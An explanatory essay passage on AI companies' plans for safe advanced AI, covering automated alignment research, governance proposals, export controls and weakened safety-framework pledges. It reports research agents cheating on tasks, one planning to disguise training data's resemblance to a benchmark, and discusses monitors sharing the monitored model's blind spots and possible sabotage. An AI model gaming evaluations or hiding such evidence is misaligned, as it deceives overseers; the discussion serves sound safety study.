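Pachocki also wrote that nobody is likely to have a satisfactory theory of generalization soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". OpenAI would then need systems it can't fully verify to help it learn how to verify them. Anthropic warned in 2025 that if its research models were inclined to sabotage the work, the company would either lose the use of its best tools or "foolishly trust them" and fail to notice the damage.

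Supporters of the plan reply that nobody has to trust a powerful system at the start. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike emphasized that OpenAI only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment research than people could. Researchers can closely check a fairly weak first system, and each later system is only slightly more capable than the one that helped align it. Each step is easier as a result, but the plan needs more of them. If each step had a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would succeed would be about 60%.

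A second reply is that developers can use a system they don't trust, as long as they watch it closely. Bowman took this approach, and Chen and colleagues give a practical example. They had a monitor review 1,601 research attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. One agent planned to describe its training data in a way that would hide the data's resemblance to a benchmark. None of the methods that the researchers reported as winners came from cheating.

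But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may have the same blind spots. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Pachocki says that evidence is getting weaker. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

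In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even honest AI agents that sabotage nothing could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next system is safe. They reason that some of the most important work consists of judgments that people get systematically wrong.

One such judgment is how much a test reveals about real behavior. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Another is how to combine evidence. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But even if the 10% figure is right for every test, a 2% chance that they share a flaw that makes all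 of them miss it raises the overall chance to at least 2%, about 2,000 times higher.

This also answers Leike's point that people have to judge human proposals too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors, but they expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And thousands of copies of one model are likely to be wrong in the same way, whereas human researchers have different training and opinions.

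Other sciences have recovered from worse mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that a substance called the aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not have the chance to correct the mistake if it leads a company to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions: train agents on tasks people can check and predict how well they will do on tasks people can't, or break difficult judgments into parts that people can check. Researchers have not yet made either work for this purpose.

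The objection is therefore weakest where an independent test can show whether an answer is right, as in most of Anthropic's experiments. It is strongest at the end of the plan, where people have to accept AI-produced evidence that a much more capable system is safe. The plan needs this last step to count as an end-state plan.

### The same tools speed up everything else

Leike acknowledged in 2022 that a system able to do alignment research might speed up AI progress even more than alignment progress, because most of the daily work is the same. He thought companies would automate AI research anyway, so building such a system might not change the overall pace. Even if he was right about the pace, his argument doesn't settle whether alignment or other AI research would benefit more.

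Capabilities will probably benefit more than alignment. Pachocki says current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and capabilities are mostly easy to measure. A researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again the same day. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of alignment ideas because each took about 30 minutes on one chip, but they expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. OpenAI likewise says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

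Companies could compensate by giving alignment research a larger share of their agents and chips. The Superalignment team's experience is a reason not to rely on a promise to do so. In its September figures, OpenAI sorts its agents' work by stage of research, such as designing, building and analysing, and does not separate alignment from capabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the figures how much of the work goes into making the next model safer and how much into making it more powerful.

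## 2023 to early 2026: from a world agency to a lead for democracies

AI tools that speed up alignment research don't give a company more time if its rivals use similar tools to build stronger models. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that governments help provide that time by inspecting the biggest AI projects and perhaps limiting how fast they advanced. By early 2025, OpenAI was asking the US government to help it stay ahead of China, and Dario Amodei had built a plan for a safe end state around a lead for democracies.

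### OpenAI's speed limit and inspectorate

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that the leading developers would therefore need to coordinate. Governments could set up a project that many existing AI projects would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year.

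OpenAI gave no figure for this limit and no unit for measuring capability. METR's time horizons, which did not exist at the time, allow a rough estimate of how much the figure matters. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year and goes from 40 hours to 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If developers allowed only one doubling a year, the same increase would take more than five years.

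OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate was more specific. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material into weapons. It would cover every project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might one day impose, and individual countries would follow. The agency would focus on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

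The nuclear comparison works fairly well for training. Inspectors can count uranium, and they could count advanced chips and look for data centres that use a lot of electricity. It works less well afterwards, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. A fixed threshold for computing power would also become less strict over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved each year, then after three years a project just under the threshold could build something that had once required eight times as much. The IAEA can report a violation but can't prevent one. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

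OpenAI's leaders argued against halting AI development altogether. They said the benefits were too great, the cost was falling, and more groups were starting projects, so a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. But an agency able to find every project above a threshold would need much of the same surveillance. The better argument for an agency is political, since governments give up less by accepting inspections than by accepting a ban.

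### Licences, one sentence and a CERN for AGI

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee six days before OpenAI published its proposal. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was building should need a licence and whether an agency should be able to revoke it, and Altman agreed to both. SecurityWeek reported that he also wanted safeguards against models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild".

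Altman acknowledged that asking for an international body sounded naive. He thought it could work because few companies made competitive chips and the United States had power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would have to accept. When Graham brought up China, Altman replied that the answer didn't have to be a world organization, as long as the controls had global effect. In his opening statement, he had also told the senators that American leadership was "critical", an idea that lasted longer than his proposal for licences.

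On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three leading developers, all signed it. This is good evidence that they were willing to acknowledge the danger in public, but the statement did not commit them to anything.

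Hassabis proposed a more gradual route. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. It could later add an AI safety research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. By early 2025 he was describing a CERN for AGI itself, an inspection agency to watch for unsafe projects, and a "technical UN" through which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

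A shared laboratory for safety research would not change the race, but one that built AGI could end it, though only if the companies, including Hassabis's own, moved their most advanced work there.

| Proposal | What its authors specified | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit on capability growth (OpenAI) | No rate and no unit | No developer had adopted one; the idea returned later in 2026 |
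| International inspectorate (OpenAI) | Powers, scope and first steps, but no threshold | No agency; Britain, the US and others had set up institutes that test models if developers agree |
| US licensing agency (Altman) | Power to grant and withdraw licences | Congress had not created one, and Altman opposed approval before release |
| Exemption for smaller projects (OpenAI) | The principle, but no cut-off | New laws in California and New York exempted companies with revenue under $500 million |
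| CERN for AGI, inspectorate and "technical UN" (Hassabis) | A separate job for each body | Governments had founded none of them |

Altman's reversal on licensing is the clearest change. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation should not leave American AI "slowed down", according to Fortune (2025). The researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, pointed out that Altman now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a notable shift in his position.

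OpenAI could say in its defence that the 2023 proposal was meant only for far more powerful systems, and that it had compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. But Altman had said yes when Graham asked about the tools OpenAI was then creating.

By September 2026, Altman had moved partly back toward the 2023 plan. He called the US government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review resembles the plan's voluntary first step, but a company can still refuse it.

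### The turn to national advantage

Altman had changed his emphasis well before Donald Trump's return to office, so the new administration can't fully explain the change. In a Washington Post article of July 2024, he wrote that the world would get either a global AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one, and that "There is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). Fourteen months earlier, he had proposed what would have been a third option, an agency that inspected American and Chinese developers alike.

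Altman asked for better security against theft, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. In remarks quoted by Axios (2024), he still mentioned the IAEA as a possible model for these institutions, but he now also suggested the body that coordinates internet domain names, which has no power to inspect a data centre or hold back a dangerous system. He did say that America would need to keep talking to China. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* nevertheless detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

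In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic answered the White House's request for ideas on a national AI plan. OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, use export policy to spread American AI abroad, and protect training on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models for national security risks, stronger security at AI companies, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Neither asked for an international inspectorate or a licensing agency.

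In these two official company submissions, Anthropic still wanted the government to examine dangerous capabilities, whereas OpenAI mostly wanted it to remove obstacles. But both companies now described safety largely as something the United States would achieve by keeping its lead in AI.

### How the entente strategy works

Altman had listed policies without explaining how they would produce a lasting peace. That October, Amodei tried to give such an explanation in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about AI's benefits. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, so he thought democracies would have to bring about a better outcome. His "current guess" at the best way to do this was an "entente strategy", a name and rough outline he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a policy research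 organization.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. It scales up its AI quickly, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to the same equipment.
3. It uses the resulting lead, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
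5. As others join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same offer and giving up the contest.

If all this worked, democracies might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Amodei called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hoped that people under dictatorships would get uncensored AI that helped them organize.

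The early steps are fairly concrete. One Dutch company makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, so a few governments can restrict supply. The later steps are much vaguer. Amodei did not say how large a lead the coalition would need, who would count as a democracy, or what would happen if a nuclear-armed state refused the offer.

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The same initiative led to the IAEA, so OpenAI's plan and Amodei's both drew on the early nuclear age. Atoms for Peace has a mixed record. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A coalition that shares AI would need a way to cut off any member that misused it, which would be easier if the coalition kept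 the models in its own data centres.

Anthropic later adopted the central idea as a company. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, it put democratic leadership in AI first among its priorities. In 2026 it published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on whether America protects its lead in computing power. Neither document makes the full bargain with adversaries company policy.

### Likeness to a pivotal act

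Amodei's entente plan depends on a decisive lead, as does a pivotal act, in which one project uses the first powerful AI to stop all the others. Andrew Critch's complaint that such plans make rivals race harder therefore partly applies to the entente, particularly because Amodei published his plan.

But MIRI pictured a small project acting for the whole world, while the entente would need elected governments, their armed forces and several companies. Voters or courts could change its course. The plan would also take years of export controls, construction and diplomacy, so the coalition could correct mistakes along the way.

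Consent is harder to assess. Countries that join for the benefits do consent, as they would to a trade agreement. An adversary would have to choose between accepting the coalition's terms and being isolated while facing a superior military. That is still coercion, though it gives the adversary more choice than it would have if tiny machines destroyed its chips overnight.

The comparison fails because the central purpose of a pivotal act was to leave nobody able to build a catastrophic AI. The entente restrains hostile governments, but companies inside the coalition continue to build stronger systems as fast as they can. The plan directly addresses the danger of a dictator with an obedient AI. But if the main danger is an AI that obeys nobody, a careless American developer is as much of a threat as a Chinese one, and the 2024 version of the plan doesn't address the threat from American developers.

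### Buying time with export controls

Amodei gave part of an answer in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. In it, Amodei restated the strategy with two important additions.

One was a set of limits on the democracies themselves. Amodei had come to rank them second to the Chinese Communist Party as a possible source of AI-enabled tyranny, because AI could let a few officials do what once required the cooperation of thousands. He said democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own people outright. He thought fully autonomous weapons also had legitimate uses,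 so he wanted great caution and strong oversight rather than a ban.

The lead also gained a purpose, which was to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every democratic company stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would keep going, and nobody had a way to make them stop. But China was several years behind in its ability to make advanced chips in quantity. If democracies refused to sell it chips and chip-making equipment, they would gain perhaps a few years. Industry standards and laws would govern the race among their own companies.

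This mechanism is real, and it makes the entente a plan for safety as well as for power. Its weakness is that a country may have a lead that none of its companies can use without falling behind domestic rivals. Suppose export controls keep the best Chinese developer two years behind, while the three leading American companies are three months apart. If all three American companies spent 18 months on safety, they would still be ahead of China. If only the leader did, both of its American rivals would overtake it within about six months.

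The plan therefore depends entirely on the common rules, and those Amodei favoured at the time were mild. He wanted to begin with laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices but not to slow down, and to add stronger laws as evidence of danger accumulated. The government had not accepted the first half of the plan either. In December 2025 Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which were more powerful than any it could previously sell there. Amodei acknowledged that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and regulation, but he did not say what Anthropic would do if they continued to.

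### Does a lead make the world safer?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that the strategy was against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics. The winner of an arms race usually ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control AGI, so both sides would lose as soon as either one built it.

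The disagreement is largely about probabilities. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian power dominating the world from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance of humanity losing control of AI from 5% to 15%. Racing would then be worthwhile only if domination were more than half as bad as losing control. Amodei accepts that misalignment is a serious risk but denies that general principles show it to be probable. Tegmark would put the chances of losing control far higher, and racing would then not be worthwhile.

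A determined rival might also attack before the lead became decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. In his own essay, Amodei warned that powerful AI might make nuclear deterrence unreliable by finding nuclear submarines or disabling the satellites that detect launches. He meant this as a reason for democracies to lead, but the Chinese government could see it as a reason to act early.

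Amodei's main reply is that the alternative is worse. China is already competing, he argues, and if AI helps to build better AI, whoever is ahead at the critical moment may gain a permanent lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, ChinaTalk quoted him as calling export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Critics took the release as a sign that the controls had failed. A capable rival gains more from each additional chip, which makes Amodei's position more plausible than it may sound. But the release also showed that a lead in chips does not guarantee an equally long lead in models.

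Amodei's claim that nobody could persuade China to stop is harder to defend. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, asked whether Amodei had just not yet found evidence that would convince Beijing, and how he might find it. Amodei made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that dictators don't want bioterrorist attacks either. The same reasoning applies to an AI that its makers can't control, if both governments believe such an AI is possible.

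Other critics doubt the motives behind the strategy. The Decoder reported accusations that Anthropic was stoking fear to limit competition, and noted the company's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In 2024, Transformer pointed out that Anthropic was raising money when Amodei published his first essay, though it thought the essay was more than a sales pitch. Anthropic does benefit when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but it also argued for regulation that the US government opposed, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

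OpenAI's 2023 plan and the entente both depend on controlling the supply of scarce chips. Altman told the Senate that this control would let America draw other countries into shared standards, while Amodei would use it to keep China out. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that keeping China out could lead to shared standards, because safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if America kept its advantage. That may be right, since a country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement. But the most obvious thing America could offer in exchange for inspections is access to chips, and in January Amodei had compared selling them to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

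## 2023 to 2026: promises to pause at danger thresholds

OpenAI's proposed inspectorate and Amodei's coalition both depended on governments. In September 2023 Anthropic published a rule it could follow alone. It would test models for dangerous abilities during training and stop if the safeguards for those abilities were not ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this promise to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy.

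One company's pause does not stop a careless rival, but Anthropic later explained that it had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, and that its own staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Part of this happened. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that eleven more companies published safety frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

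### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A chess program was ASL-1. The chatbots of the time were ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people.

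Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. It would release the model only if expert testers tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Developers can't test a model continuously, so it might become dangerous between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and to design tests that gave a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a dangerous ability would appear at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model at just under 100 units, find nothing, and test again at just under 400, still short of 600. With only a threefold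 buffer, the warning would come at 200, and a model that passed just below that might not be tested again until almost 800, well past the danger point.

A warning would set off these steps:

1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
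4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and decide whether to delete it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

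OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks that set different points for pausing. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI uses two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI could keep training such a model under suitable security but would not release it without sufficient safeguards. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI would need safeguards even while developing the model. DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for speeding up AI research, and for misalignment. By December 2025, nine of the twelve companies had stated conditions for halting a release, according to METR.

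### Exceptions for rivals

Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the supporting requirements. The company would now test every six months instead of every three, and it dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains the second change on its page of policy updates, admitting that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict any buffer with confidence.

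Anthropic also widened the emergency exception. Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below, saying that this added needless complexity. Two months later it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

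In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. That September, DeepMind began to allow risk relative to competitors to inform its release decisions. By the end of 2025, all three companies had reserved the right to let a rival's conduct affect their precautions, which Anthropic had refused to do in 2023.

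### What version 3 removed and added

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models until safeguards had brought the risk to an acceptable level. It removed that language in February 2026.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the single set of rules in older versions with two lists. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The second is what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", including security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves once AI can dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic says it will work towards the second list but can't commit to following it alone.

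Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In October 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That estimate uses a later baseline, but it suggests that the company may be near this threshold.

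| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
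| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's table, but it follows from the other three. It describes the situation that most end-state plans are meant to address.

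In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure, including a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report would cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and give its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons relied heavily on what competitors were doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, would both have to approve the report. Anthropic also sets public, nonbinding goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them.

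In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That was never in doubt, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, kept the recommendations to industry separate.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It wrote that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

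The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under version 3, Anthropic can report that the risk is unacceptably high and still continue, so it has less reason to hide the danger.

Anthropic's remaining reasons were practical. It had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future systems and preferred to ask developers for a convincing argument that each system was safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added in his own blog post that protection against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher levels, and to replace promises it might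 not be able to keep with difficult but achievable ones.

The concern about incentives applied to a real case in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced this threshold with the much higher one about doubling the pace of progress. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models approached it. In Anthropic's defence, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the original threshold.

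### The critics' answer

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change meant Anthropic no longer promised to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't make.

His question exposes a weakness in the conditional promises. Suppose three companies each promise to match the others' precautions once there is strong evidence that those precautions exist. If all three start out careful, each has a reason to stay careful. But they could also all start out careless, change nothing, and truthfully say that they are keeping their promises. Anthropic's old policy was supposed to solve this by having one company go first.

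Williams and Freund were also worried at first. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report admitting unacceptable risk will not have the same effect. They expect that other companies may weaken their promises without adding Anthropic's new disclosures. They add that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. It could also have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, with fairly little sacrifice.

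They eventually came to a more favourable view. In their account, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little to the existing danger. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the company had not lowered any protection already in place.

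This is a reasonable defence of being honest in 2026, but it also supports much of the complaint from people who feel misled. Many of them had read the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic's 2023 footnote shows that it had already foreseen the collective action problem, including the temptation to point to competitors, and had decided to resist that temptation.

### "Silent Revision"

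*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether readers could have followed these changes from the companies' own announcements. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers with more than one labelled version. These pairs contained 710 commitments, ranging in strength from "we must" to "we may".

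Each commitment was coded as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or added. A commitment that was strengthened in some ways and weakened in others counted as weakened. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, its trigger, who acted, how strongly it bound the company, what the company disclosed, or what followed from a result. Rewording and renumbering did not count as material.

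Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of each material change. A change was announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if the account named only the topic, and silent if it did neither. xAI published no accounts at all, so its changes form a separate category. These examples come from the study:

| Kind of change | Earlier version | Later version | Company's account |
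|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, announced | Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold | Meta may release it if safeguards reduce the risk | The change log said so |
| Weakened, partially announced | DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research gave doubled progress as an example | The threshold gives no figure | DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Weakened, silent | OpenAI would continue to enable outside research and government access | OpenAI has discretion over outside evaluation | None of its twelve listed changes mentioned this |
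| Removed, silent | Anthropic would keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | No mention |
| Relocated, silent | Anthropic planned security audits in its main policy | A separate compliance document covers independent reviews | No mention |
| Weakened, no account | xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | xAI describes its criteria only in words | xAI published none |

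Some developers also strengthened or added commitments. DeepMind strengthened ten and weakened six in its latest revision, and Meta added 57 in 2026.

In the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes = 252/392 = 64%

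lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118/392 = 30%

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also announced these changes less clearly than they announced strengthenings. By the strict measure, which counts a change as silent unless the company said what had changed, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, which counts a change as silent only if the company didn't mention the topic at all, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to tell apart. Companies were therefore more likely to mention a topic without saying what had changed when they had weakened a commitment than when they had strengthened one.

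Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words, but 58 of the version's 86 material changes were still silent by the strict measure. A redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, leaves no change silent. Anthropic published redlines for five of its other revisions, so Zhu left those revisions out of the totals. The 64% therefore covers only revisions without a redline, and Anthropic's overall record is better than its share of the total suggests.

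The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient one. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%. The models' codes often differed on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate is 49% if whole sections of a framework are the unit of counting.

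### Scores and grades

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their organization, SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. For each company and criterion, the team gave a score, quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

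Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by copying others. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause.

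These percentages show how closely each company's document matches a standard, not how likely the company is to be safe. Three of the team had helped write that standard. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that young companies may naturally score below industries with decades of practice, and that their scoring involves judgment. The study came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to a policy the company has since replaced.

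The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, grades the companies more broadly. It is also an advocate, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its July 2025 AI Safety Index used 33 indicators in six areas. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control.

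When the Future of Life Institute set out its evidence again in late 2025, it found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that AGI would remain controlled or aligned. None of the eight companies had published numerical limits on the risk of failure. The institute applied a demanding test, listing Anthropic's three scenarios and OpenAI's safety principles as relevant work but not as explanations of how the companies would succeed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, replied that it did not yet have a strategy and was working on one. OpenAI pointed to its research cautioning against training models in ways that teach them to hide their reasoning.

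Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mainly on public documents and research, and on a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was again the weakest category. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts".

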